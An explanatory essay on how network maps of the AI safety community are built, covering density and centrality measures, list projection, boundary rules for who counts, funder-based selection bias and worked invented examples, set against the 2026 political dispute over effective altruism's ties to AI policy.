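# Who counts and which ties are missing in network maps of the AI safety community

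## What a network map of the AI safety community measures

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. A network map of the AI safety community shows people or organisations as points and the links between them as lines. Mapmakers usually report how closely connected the whole group is and which members are most central.

Anyone making a network map must decide who is in it and what counts as a link before calculating anything from it. *Social Network Analysis* (Marin and Wellman, 2009) defines a social network as a set of nodes connected by one or more relations. Here, a node is a person or an organisation, and a tie is a link of a stated kind between two nodes. A map's boundary rule determines which nodes and which kinds of tie it includes.

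There is no agreed definition of what belongs to the field of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the obvious definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk about it.

On the second question, Marin and Wellman report a classification of relations into similarities (two people sit on the same board), social relations (they are married or friends), interactions (one advises the other) and flows (one sends the other money). Grants, board seats and shared papers leave public documents, and ties found in these documents are recorded ties. Marriages and partnerships, family links, close friendships, shared homes and informal advising are personal ties, which mostly leave no public documents. Recorded and personal ties can follow different patterns.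 Marin and Wellman cite John Padgett's study of eight kinds of relation among elite families in fifteenth-century Florence. The Medici used economic ties to win political support from neighbouring families, and marriage and friendship with more distant families to keep up their status. A map based only on account books would have missed the marriages and friendships.

### The measures, on five people

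Take five people, V, W, X, Y and Z. V, W and X all know one another, X also knows Y, and Z knows nobody. That gives n = 5 nodes and m = 4 ties.

A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another through ties. Here, V, W, X and Y form one component, and Z is alone in the other.

Density is the share of possible ties that exist, 2m/(n(n−1)) for m ties among n nodes. These five people have four of the ten possible ties, so the density is 0.4. Mean degree is the average number of ties per node, 2m/n, which is 1.6 here.

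Density and mean degree are easy to confuse, but density falls as a group grows if mean degree stays the same. Density equals mean degree divided by n−1, where n is the number of people in the group. If people have four ties each on average, a group of 11 has a density of 0.4, a group of 101 has 0.04 and a group of 1,001 has 0.004, although people in the largest group are no more isolated than those in the smallest. Comparing the densities of groups of different sizes is therefore not very informative unless their mean degrees are also given.

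Centrality measures score single nodes. The simplest is degree, the number of ties a node has; X has three.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. For each pair of other nodes, it takes the share of their shortest paths that pass through the node, then adds up these shares. Suppose V, W and X all know each other, and Y knows only X. V and W can reach Y only through X, so X scores 2 and everyone else scores 0. If W and Y also know each other, V has two equally short routes to Y, one through X and one through W. X's score drops to one half, though it has lost no ties. Betweenness is often this sensitive to a single tie, so a missed tie can distort the scores. A mapmaker who failed to find the tie between W and Y would still give X a score of 2.

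A node's eigenvector centrality is high when its neighbours' scores are high. Each node's score is the sum of its neighbours' scores divided by λ, a constant for the whole network (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who has a tie to whom). The scores can be computed by giving every node a score of 1, replacing each node's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, rescaling, and repeating until the scores stop changing. In the original five-person network, λ is about 2.17.

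| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| W | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V and Y both score zero on betweenness, but V's eigenvector score is nearly twice Y's because V is part of the triangle and Y is only attached to it. "Central" can therefore mean having many ties, being well placed between others, or being close to well-connected people, so anyone who names the most central person on a map should say which measure they used. When a network is split into separate components, the usual eigenvector calculation gives a zero to everybody outside one of them, however active they are in their own.

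Marin and Wellman treat degree as a sign of activity and density as a mathematical expression of cohesion, solidarity or constraint. Cohesion reinforces shared norms, and they call constraint "a more negative framing of reinforced norms". The same density can therefore support either a friendly or a hostile description.

### How lists become ties

Public documents contain lists of people, such as a paper's authors, a board's members or a house's residents, but seldom state that two people are linked. Projection turns these lists into direct ties by joining every pair of people on the same list.

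A list of k people yields k(k−1)/2 ties, so two co-authors make one tie, a board of five makes ten, and a paper with forty authors makes 780. Wang (2026) reports in the *Stanford Review* article *INVESTIGATION* that 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal to the government to slow the automation of AI development. If a mapmaker counted a shared signature as a tie, the letter would produce 844,350 ties, most presumably between people who have never met.

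Even a paper with 20 authors can inflate density. If twenty of forty researchers pair up to write ten papers and the other twenty write one paper together, the pairs contribute 10 ties and the joint paper contributes 190, which is 95% of the total. The network then has 200 of its 780 possible ties, a density of about 26%. Without the joint paper, the density would be 1.3%.

*Triadic closure in two-mode networks* (2010) explains that each tie in an ordinary network is assumed to arise separately, whereas in a network projected from shared events, a single event creates many ties at once. For networks of users and the objects they use, *Using tf-idf as an edge weighting scheme in user-object bipartite networks* (2013) reports that projecting the data onto the users can inflate the number of links by up to 200 times. Projection also produces clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to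 have ties to one another. In *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020), Benson, Liu and Yin ran simulations with parameters from real datasets and found that projection alone could explain much of the clustering in some of them. Tight clusters in a co-authorship map are therefore weak evidence of a clique in the everyday sense.

Projection also discards information. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) gives the example of four actors who appear together in one film and four actors connected by six separate pairings. Projection turns both into the same fully connected group of four. A projected map of AI safety likewise would not distinguish four people who once signed the same report from four people who have all worked closely with each other.

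Projected ties can reflect real contact, since five people on a board do meet, but such a tie looks the same on the map as one from a list of hundreds. A mapmaker can weight each tie from a group of k people by 1/(k−1), so that each member's ties from that group add up to one whatever its size. Alternatively, the mapmaker can analyse the membership lists directly, without projecting them.

Projection can also work in the other direction, linking organisations through the people they share. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) follows the career of Page Hedley. Hedley runs the nonprofit Guidelight, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, and earlier worked at OpenAI, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the charity Longview Philanthropy. A map that joins any two organisations with a past or present staff member in common would have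 ten ties among these five organisations from Hedley's career alone.

### Four overlapping populations

The people on these maps come mostly from four populations.

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money or time. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. AI safety is one of the movement's several causes. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more money.

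Rationalists are a community that formed around online writing about how to think and decide well. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) traces the community's beginning to the blog *Overcoming Bias*, around 2006–07. Its main forum today is LessWrong, where many researchers first publish their work on alignment (making AI systems act according to human values).

Academic researchers work in university departments and publish through conferences and journals. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most of them long regarded alignment as "very fringe", though the subject is now popular with computer science students.

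Staff at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do safety work with access to models that outsiders cannot examine. Transformer reports that from about 2022 these companies tightened control over what employees could publish. Maps built from papers therefore probably miss some of these employees' working ties.

One person can belong to all four, and many move between them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from AI companies, and has hired former staff of funding and recruiting organisations affiliated with effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, spread across industry, universities and policy organisations.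 By contrast, Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that AI safety now has its own recruitment programmes and is becoming a separate movement, which many people join because they care about AI and not because of effective altruism.

Many of the people concerned reject the labels "effective altruism" and "AI safety". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now distances himself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of the term, "I don't identify with that terminology." The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* calls the connection to effective altruism obvious and notes that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Evasion is one possible motive, but commenters on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a forum post about people who call themselves only "adjacent" to the movement, suggest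 several others: disagreement with its views on AI, a wish to look impartial, worry about future jobs, and disappointment with its leaders. One commenter shares many of the principles but refuses the name because outsiders take it to describe a subculture. Olvera reports that many people who do AI safety work would rather not carry that label either. A map that relies on self-description will leave such people out, while one that relies on the mapmaker's judgment will include people who object.

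### Why the numbers matter

In the autumn of 2026, this network became a political issue. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that organisations tied to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. Wang used jobs, grants and political donations to trace a "sprawling network" of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits.

Bak-Coleman argues that the outside groups proposing to evaluate AI companies cannot look independent to a reasonable outsider, whatever their staff intend, because billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. This is a claim about both density (the organisations are intertwined) and betweenness (a few charities stand between the money and the evaluators). The essay's interactive map cites primary sources for its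 ties, but Bak-Coleman says it is "by no means exhaustive".

The critics disagree about what the network is for. Wang thinks it manufactured support for slowing AI down. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies to stop AI. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that the money increasingly circulates among effective altruists. All three accounts involve the same ties, so a density figure could not show which is right.

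Defenders mostly accept that the ties exist but dispute what they mean. Sella Nevo, who directed a research centre at the RAND Corporation, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. Transformer also says a tight network is unsurprising in a field that "labored almost alone for close to a decade", but warns that it can lead to groupthink and at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. Transformer has a stake in the question because its main funder, as it discloses, is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work.

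Other defenders question how much the network explains. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. If the survey is accurate, the worry extends well beyond a small group, though the survey does not show who first spread it. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusations about the network for their own ends, but grants that many well-funded groups do campaign about AI risk.

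High density fits both accounts, because it could come from a coordinated bloc or from a small field whose members have few other colleagues. Comparing the field with others of similar size and age would help, as would mapping it at different dates. But falling density would not prove the defenders right, because density drops in any group that grows faster than its members add ties. Betweenness, which measures the share of shortest paths that run through a given person or organisation, is more useful here. If newcomers arrive by other routes and find money and jobs elsewhere, as Olvera suggests, that share should shrink for Open Philanthropy and the older organisations around it. If newcomers depend on the same few funders, it should hold steady or rise, even as the field grows sparser.

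## Deciding who belongs to the AI safety community

To find out whether newcomers to AI safety depend on the same few funders, researchers must first decide who is in the field. Sociologists call this the boundary specification problem. *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Laumann, Marsden and Prensky, 1989) argues that network data often fail to match the social structures people live in. The data are valid only if the boundary fits the system under study, so a boundary that suits one question can be wrong for another.

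### Members' definition or the analyst's

Laumann and colleagues distinguished two approaches to deciding who belongs to a group. In the realist approach, the members themselves define who belongs. In the nominalist approach, the analyst sets criteria to suit the research question, even if the people who meet them don't see themselves as part of a group. Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, adds that members may disagree about who belongs, and that analysts should check whether their boundary matches the members' own sense of it.

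Either approach can use several kinds of rule. Marin and Wellman illustrate three with the example of heart disease researchers. A position-based rule includes everyone employed in a hospital cardiology department. An event-based rule includes everyone who attended at least two cardiology conferences in the past three years. A relation-based rule starts with people who published in a key cardiology journal, then adds their co-authors, and then those people's co-authors. Analysts can also combine rules or use a reputational rule, which includes the people informants name as important.

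AI safety has fewer departments, professional associations and journals that outsiders recognise than cardiology does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to the subject.

Even a small, well-documented group can be hard to define. Prell, Miller Hesed and colleagues (2021), in *Transdisciplinarity and Shifting Network Boundaries*, mapped the people involved in a climate project on a peninsula in Maryland. Nineteen key participants helped the team list 55 names at first. Others heard about the project and asked to join, and after two years the list had 83 names. The team then removed people who had barely taken part, kept active people who had ignored its surveys, and ended with 60. AI safety is spread over several countries and has no organiser who could supply a first list.

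### What "AI safety" covers

A nominalist, who sets a network's boundary by the researcher's own criteria, needs a definition of AI safety, and the available ones disagree. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and limits its own analysis to three kinds of technical work: robustness (keeping systems reliable in unusual conditions or under attack), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reward learning (getting a model to learn what people want). This leaves out lawyers and policy analysts. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, found that participants shared no single concise definition. Some took safety to mean that a system stays out of bad states, some that it withstands adversaries, and some that it treats the people around it well.

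Definitions of AI safety differ on whether it covers deliberate attacks. CSET includes work on data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, which makes data poisoning a matter of security. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that even AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly about security, because they enforce limits the developer has set and do not show that the whole system, including its users, poses an acceptable risk. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, so a search for organisations with "safety" in their names would no longer find it.

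Studies also differ on whether research on harm to particular groups of people counts as AI safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and its prominent clusters include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses a language model to classify papers, puts discrimination under AI ethics. It reserves "AI safety" for work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This is narrower than the scope of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by international experts that also covers systemic risks. *Whose Safety?* calls its definitions "our main design decision". Its definition of safety is deliberately narrow because the paper examines where research on race falls under the definition that AI companies act on, and leaves aside whether race "really" belongs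 to safety.

The definition of the community can also determine a map's result in advance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field. This history may be accurate, but a map that includes only people from this tradition will show many effective altruists because of who was eligible for inclusion.

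### Whom each rule adds and drops

The simplest method is to ask people in a survey whether they work on AI safety. This adds students, volunteers and independent researchers who appear on no payroll, but misses people who reject the label or do not reply. Only 42 of the 83 people on the Maryland list answered the last survey, and some of those who did not were active in the project. People who feel they belong are probably more likely to answer, so surveys tend to show a close-knit movement with company staff at its edges.

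Employer lists include everyone who works at certain organisations. One count from September 2025 put the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one), across 70 organisations doing technical work and 45 doing non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. An academic at one of the listed centres objected that this counts the staff of AI safety organisations and leaves out the many people who do safety work at places that do not use the label. Employer lists can also include office staff who do no safety work. Their advantage is that they include isolates (people with no recorded ties), whom other rules tend to miss. Including isolates lowers the network's density, so the field looks less connected. If the mapmaker also ties all colleagues to one another, the field looks like a set of tight clusters, one for each employer.

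Defining membership by conference attendance, or by posts on a forum such as LessWrong, includes people who are curious about AI safety but do not work on it. It leaves out those who cannot travel, do not write in English or are not allowed to discuss their work. Kossinets considers attendance especially error-prone because people who go to events may be more sociable than those who stay away. If a mapmaker uses one conference both to choose the members and to define the ties, everyone on the map has a tie to everyone else because they all attended, and the density is exactly 1.

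Collections of papers leave out funders, organisers, most policy staff and company researchers who do not publish. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company with an estimated 50 employees, had published little more than a 217-word statement by the spring of 2026, so it would hardly appear. Such collections also include people who helped with a single article, and they overrepresent universities and the companies that publish most.

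Anyone mapping the community from publications must also decide which papers count as AI safety. A keyword search for "AI safety" misses researchers who call the same work "robustness". A classifier can find work under other names, but its results depend on the definition its makers supply. Lietz explains in *Drawing impossible boundaries* that fields are hard to separate within a publication database because they overlap so much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used different rules for the two fields they compared. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences, while their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier review and from a list of 35 laboratories and other individual authors. A company researcher's paper on biased language models would count as ethics if it appeared at one of those conferences, but might count as safety if it appeared only on the company's website.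 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge possible selection bias. They also left out blog posts, including those on LessWrong, because posts usually lack useful metadata.

Snowballing starts with a few known members, called seeds, and follows their contacts outwards. adams and Lubbers (2023), in *Social Network Data Collection*, describe it as a usual method for groups with no clear edge. Relation-based rules like this tend to produce larger and broader networks and can find people whom no list includes. But *Institutional Approaches for Studying System-Oriented Networks* (2024) warns that snowballing can systematically miss isolates and separate subgroups. Everyone in a snowball from one seed can be reached from that seed, so the result is always a single component and cannot test whether AI safety is one community or several. The seeds also tend to look central, because the mapmaker has traced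 all of their contacts but only some of the contacts of the people found last.

### Starting from one funder

A list of one funder's grantees is easy to obtain, but it includes organisations the funder supports for other reasons, unless the mapmaker removes them. It also leaves out company teams and anyone with different backers, and makes the funder central before the analysis begins.

Suppose a mapmaker treats a funder's 20 grantees as the whole field and draws a tie for each grant. The map then has 21 nodes and 20 ties, each linking a grantee to the funder. The grantees form 190 pairs, and the only path between the two members of any pair runs through the funder. This gives the funder a betweenness of 190, the highest possible on a map of this size. Any foundation with 20 grantees would get the same score if mapped this way, even if it had given each of them only $500.

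Adding other ties only partly solves this. If 30 of the 190 pairs also share a board member, those pairs are tied directly, and their shortest path no longer runs through the funder. The other 160 have no direct tie, so the two-step path through the funder is still among their shortest, and the funder gets at least part of the credit for connecting each pair.

Open Philanthropy may be as important as it looks on the map, but the map is not evidence of that. A fair test would select organisations by a rule that ignores funding, such as having published an evaluation of an AI model in the past two years, and then record all their funders. If 60% of them relied on Open Philanthropy, that would be informative, because the same rule could have produced a figure of 10%. It would be just as misleading to select only university departments with public research money and conclude that Open Philanthropy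 hardly matters.

A hand-picked list can have a similar effect. One graph of funding chains in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) was based on a public database of donations. The graph was too large to read with every individual donor included, so its maker whitelisted a few organisations and people and kept all donations among them, whatever cause they supported. The result had many connections and some long chains, the longest with seven members. But an acquaintance's remark about long chains had prompted the graph, and anyone choosing a few names from memory will tend to choose well-connected ones, so the graph shows that long chains exist but not how common they are.

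One individual donor was on the whitelist because the same acquaintance had suggested it, and the layout software happened to put this donor at the top of the graph. One reader said the graph made AI safety look like that donor's empire. Another pointed out that it showed the donor and Open Philanthropy as equals, though Open Philanthropy had given about a thousand times as much.

### Which ties count

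Kossinets points out that a network study has to decide which relations to include, as well as which people. Sometimes the subject makes this choice easy. A study of how HIV spreads can perhaps manage with two relations, sexual contact and needle sharing. It is much harder to say which relations matter for the spread of ideas or the growth of a movement, which is what most claims about the AI safety network concern. A worry about AI could pass from one person to another through a grant, a job, a shared paper, a shared house or a blog comment.

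Laumann and colleagues warned against choosing ties from "data that are merely convenient", because leaving out an important kind of tie can make the whole analysis meaningless. For AI safety, the convenient data are grant databases and lists of authors. A mapmaker who uses only these assumes that whatever the map is supposed to trace passes through money and publications, and should state that assumption.

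Ties that lead out of the group are also easy to forget. Kossinets describes a study of romantic relationships at an American high school, in which more than half of the relationships pupils reported were with people from outside the school. The network of couples within the school left these out. Similarly, on a map that shows only members, an AI safety researcher with five ties inside the field and fifty to other computer scientists looks as insular as a researcher with only the five inside ties. A map meant to show that the field is closed to outsiders must record at least the number of outside ties.

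### Hard cases

The following four people are invented. An engineer at an AI company trains models to refuse dangerous requests. She has published nothing, avoids conferences and describes her job as machine learning, but she works for a well-known safety researcher. A university researcher studies racial bias in hiring software and has no contact with the best-known people in AI safety. A lawyer is spending a year in a legislator's office on a fellowship that a large safety funder pays for. An investor supports companies founded by well-known safety researchers, and four of these companies list her as a director or adviser. The lawyer and the investor both go to AI safety conferences and say that they work in AI safety.

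| Inclusion rule | Engineer | Fairness researcher | Policy fellow | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says they work in AI safety | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listed by a safety organisation or company safety team | Yes | No | No | Yes, four times |
| Attended a safety conference | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrote a paper that fits a narrow definition | No | No | No | No |
| Wrote a paper that fits a broad definition | No | Yes | No | No |
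| Received money from the large funder | No | No | Yes | No |
| Works with a well-known safety researcher | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The engineer probably has the most direct effect on how an AI model behaves, yet only two of the seven rules include her. A map of who shapes the models should select people by what they do, not by job title. Including whole companies would add thousands of people who have nothing to do with safety, while including only official safety teams would make membership depend on how each company organises its staff.

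Whether fairness researchers belong to the AI safety community is still disputed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe arguments over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and a boundary rule can easily favor one side. Leaving fairness researchers out makes AI safety look narrower, more uniform and closer to effective altruism, but many of them might object to being included. The mapmaker can mark them as a separate group and report results with and without them.

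A lawyer on a policy fellowship may be back in private practice next year, so the main question is how long to count them as a member. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field. A map that keeps every past fellow would therefore include a fair number of people who have left.

The investor resembles a real case. In the spring of 2026, a contractor for MATS tried to list every AI safety organisation with its staff and spending, and found the same person in senior positions at four of them. This person had funded many safety organisations and had often taken a leadership or advisory role in them. Adding up the staff lists would count this person four times. A map of people should show the investor as one node with four affiliations. If the mapmaker treats the four entries as different people, the map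 loses someone who links four organisations. Merging two people who share a name creates a false link. On a map of organisations, the investor produces six ties, one between each pair of the four organisations, so the mapmaker should record whether each role is a full-time job or an occasional advisory one.

Counting organisations' staff raises similar problems. The September 2025 count includes one organisation twice in its technical list, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. It also records ten staff at the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the MATS contractor found none, because the association is a coalition of existing institutions. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps administer grants for Coefficient Giving, handles expenses for 26 research groups and pays some researchers' living costs, but it also supports work unrelated to AI. A training programme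 called Non-Trivial devotes an estimated 10–25% of its effort to AI risk. Counting a fifth of its staff may be reasonable for a total, but a network map has to either include or exclude each person. No organisation's list included the contractor, who had spent weeks counting the field.

### Writing the rule before collecting data

Policy researchers often study groups with no clear boundary. *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains* (Nowell, Velez and colleagues, 2018) draws on three network studies to show that different boundaries reveal different features, such as isolates, separate subgroups or long-lasting ties, so the mapmaker has to know which features matter to the question. *Institutional Approaches for Studying System-Oriented Networks* advises starting with an outcome and the system that produces it, and only then writing rules for who is included. If the outcome is air quality,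 the network could consist of polluters, the bodies that try to reduce pollution, or both.

For AI safety, a mapmaker could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question and the outcome it concerns. "Who is central in AI safety?" is too vague. "Do the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities depend on a few funders?" is specific enough.
2. State which definition of AI safety the map uses, and say where it puts security, fairness and policy work.
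3. Write a rule for including nodes that does not assume the answer. If the question is about a funder's importance, do not select organisations by whether they received its money.
4. List the kinds of tie to record, and explain why each of the others is missing. Decide how to count ties to outsiders.
5. Set a start and end date, and say how long someone remains a member after leaving a job or fellowship.
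6. Decide how to treat people with several posts, organisations that belong to other organisations, and names that may refer to the same person.
7. Have two people apply the rule separately to about twenty difficult cases. If they often disagree, rewrite it.
8. Name the people the rule is likely to miss, and choose a second reasonable rule for comparison before seeing any results.

For the question in step 1, the rule might include every organisation outside the AI companies that tested a company's model for dangerous abilities between January 2025 and June 2026, according to reports published by the companies or the testers. It would also include every funder that supplied at least 10% of such an organisation's income in either year. The ties would be grants, contracts, shared board members and direct moves by staff from one organisation to another. Every funder would have at least one tie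 because of how the rule selects them, but the rule wouldn't determine which had the most. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, so the mapmaker should also commit to trying 5% and 20%.

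## How the choice of members changes density and centrality

A small invented network shows how much a boundary rule can change density and centrality. E1 to E4 work for funders and nonprofits, and all four have ties to one another. L1 to L4 work at AI labs, and their ties form a ring (L1–L2, L2–L3, L3–L4 and L4–L1). A1 to A4 are academics, and their ties are A1–A2 and A3–A4. Three more ties, E1–L1, L2–A1 and L2–A3, connect the groups. In total, the network has 12 people and 15 ties.

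| Who is included | People | Ties | Possible ties | Density | Mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E only | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| E and L | 8 | 11 | 28 | 0.39 | 2.75 |
| L and A | 8 | 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| Everyone | 12 | 15 | 66 | 0.23 | 2.50 |

The rows differ only in who is counted, and the relationships between people stay the same. A map of only the funders and nonprofits has every possible tie, while a map of all twelve people has fewer than a quarter of its possible ties. Leaving out the academics removes 38 of the 66 possible ties but only four of the actual ones, so density rises from 0.23 to 0.39.

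Two maps can also have the same density but very different structures. The map of E and A, which leaves out the lab staff, has eight people and eight ties, as does the map of L and A. Everyone on the L and A map is connected to everyone else, directly or through others, but the E and A map splits into three components, and only eight of its 28 pairs are connected.

### Counting the paths

The boundary also decides who comes out as most central. These are the betweenness scores of the three people whose positions change most:

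| Person | E and L | L and A | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12 | not included | 24 |
| L1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 30.5 |
| L2 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 34.5 |

L2's score of 34.5 on the full map can be counted by hand. Without L2, the network would break into three pieces: A1 and A2, A3 and A4, and the other seven people.

- Each of the four academics can reach each of those seven only through L2, which gives 4 × 7 = 28 pairs.
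- A1 and A2 can reach A3 and A4 only through L2, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 more.
- L3 can reach L1 in two equally short ways round the ring, one through L2 and one through L4. The same goes for L3 and each of E1 to E4, since they all connect through L1. L2 gets half the credit for each of these five pairs, or 2.5.

If the map leaves out the academics, the first two items disappear and L2 keeps only the 2.5. L4 has the same score, so nothing on the E and L map distinguishes the most central person in the full network from an ordinary member of the ring. L1 also drops to 2.5 when the map leaves out the funders and nonprofits, because 28 of L1's 30.5 points on the full map come from connecting E1 through E4 with the seven people on the other side.

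Raw betweenness scores are not comparable between maps of different sizes, because a larger map has more pairs of people to connect. The highest possible score is (n−1)(n−2)/2, which is 21 for eight people and 55 for twelve. Adding the academics to the E and L map more than doubles L1's score but lowers it from 60% to 55% of the maximum. L2's score rises from 12% to 63% of the maximum.

Eigenvector centrality changes the ranking again. On the full map, E1 scores highest (set at 1.00), followed by E2, E3 and E4 at 0.89, because the four are all tied to one another. L1 scores 0.46 and L2 only 0.25, but L2 ranks first on the L and A map. So a critic who thinks funders dominate the field can cite the eigenvector scores on the full map, while a defender can start from labs and universities and find no dominant funder. Both could do this in good faith, having started with the people they thought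 of first.

### Size and density

Much of the drop in density from 1.00 to 0.23 comes from the map's larger size. Density is mean degree divided by n−1, and mean degree fell only from 3 to 2.5. If each person has ten ties, a map of 50 people has a density of 0.20, while a map of 1,815 people, the number of authors in the LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together*, has a density of 0.006.

*Comparing Social Networks* (Faust, 2006) gives an extreme example, comparing friendly encounters among five colobus monkeys with a map of 124,651 points on the internet. The monkey network had a density of 0.6 and the internet map 0.000027, even though the monkeys had fewer ties each on average (2.4 against 3.3).

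This would matter less if people in larger groups had proportionally more ties, but there is good reason to doubt that they do when the ties are personal relationships. Krivitsky, Handcock and Morris (2010), in *Adjusting for Network Size and Composition Effects in Exponential-Family Random Graph Models*, point out that people have limited time and energy for relationships, and that someone looking for a partner responds to their own lack of one, not to the population average. They mention a study of friendships in schools with between 71 and 2,209 pupils. If density were the same in every school and pupils in the smallest averaged five friends each, pupils in the largest would average 158.

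In some networks, mean degree (the average number of ties per member) does rise as the network grows, as Krivitsky and colleagues acknowledge. *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (Dutta, Ray and Clauset, 2026) measured how fast it rises across 254 real networks, 88 of them social. In the social networks, mean degree rose roughly as 4.2 × n^0.13, where n is the number of members. Going from 50 people to 1,815 would therefore raise mean degree from about 7 to about 11, while density would still fall from 0.14 to 0.006. The formula describes only the central tendency, and mean degree varied almost a hundredfold among social networks of similar size, partly because connections on online platforms take so little effort. It therefore can't be used to determine how many ties an AI safety researcher ought to have.

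A large group can have low density and still be more cohesive than a small one. Friedkin (1981), in *The development of structure in random networks*, added ties at random to groups of 20, 40 and 60 people and checked what share of pairs could reach each other, directly or through others. At a density of 0.04, the share was 5% in the groups of 20 and 77% in the groups of 60. That density means about eight ties among 20 people, too few to link many of them, but about 71 ties among 60 people. In random networks, large connected pieces start to form once there are more than about half as many ties as people. Real networks are not random, and ties that bunch together in cliques connect fewer people, so the exact percentages will not apply to them. Friedkin's conclusion that researchers should not use density to compare the cohesion of groups of different sizes still applies.

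Differences in how many ties people have also become harder to see in density as maps grow. In a map of 50 people, density is 0.10 if each person has five ties and 0.61 if each has thirty. In a map of 1,815 people, the corresponding densities are 0.003 and 0.017. Most readers would call both very sparse, although working with thirty colleagues is quite different from working with five.

The choice of members can also affect measures built on larger patterns. Faust compared 51 networks of people and animals by how often each possible arrangement of ties among three members occurred. Density and simple features of pairs, such as whether ties were mutual, accounted for about two thirds of the similarity between networks. So if AI safety had more closed triangles than some other field, the reason might only be that its map was smaller or denser.

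Mapmakers sometimes remove people from a network to make it easier to analyse. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* started with 20,690 authors, but the full network was too sparse for the analysis, so it dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564. The choice is defensible and openly stated in the paper, but it cuts the number of possible ties by 95%, from about 214 million to about 10 million. Even if mean degree stayed the same, density would be four and a half times as high.

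### People at the edge of the map

Like L1 on the L and A map, anyone whose most important ties lead to excluded people looks peripheral. An adviser who spends most of the week with government officials may be the AI safety field's main route into government, but might have only one tie on a map of AI safety organisations.

*Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (2025) compares an observed network with a reconstruction that fills in its missing links. Some people with very few observed links are highly central in the reconstruction. A programme that picked people by their observed centrality would therefore pick the wrong ones.

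This type of error is hard to detect from the data alone. Kossinets cites a 1930s study of 14 men who worked in one room of an electrical plant. Sociologists have analysed the ties among these men many times, but nobody knows how the men's contacts outside the room affected what happened there.

One remedy is to collect data on more people than the map will score. *Characterizing the Diversity of Dynamics in Complex Networks Without Border Effects* (2008) recommends leaving border nodes, those with links to the uncollected part of the network, out of the measurements. Sometimes their neighbours have to be left out too. In the invented example, a mapmaker interested in the lab staff would gather the ties of all twelve people but publish scores only for L1 to L4. In a real field, the additional people would also have ties to people outside the data, so this reduces the distortion but doesn't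 remove it.

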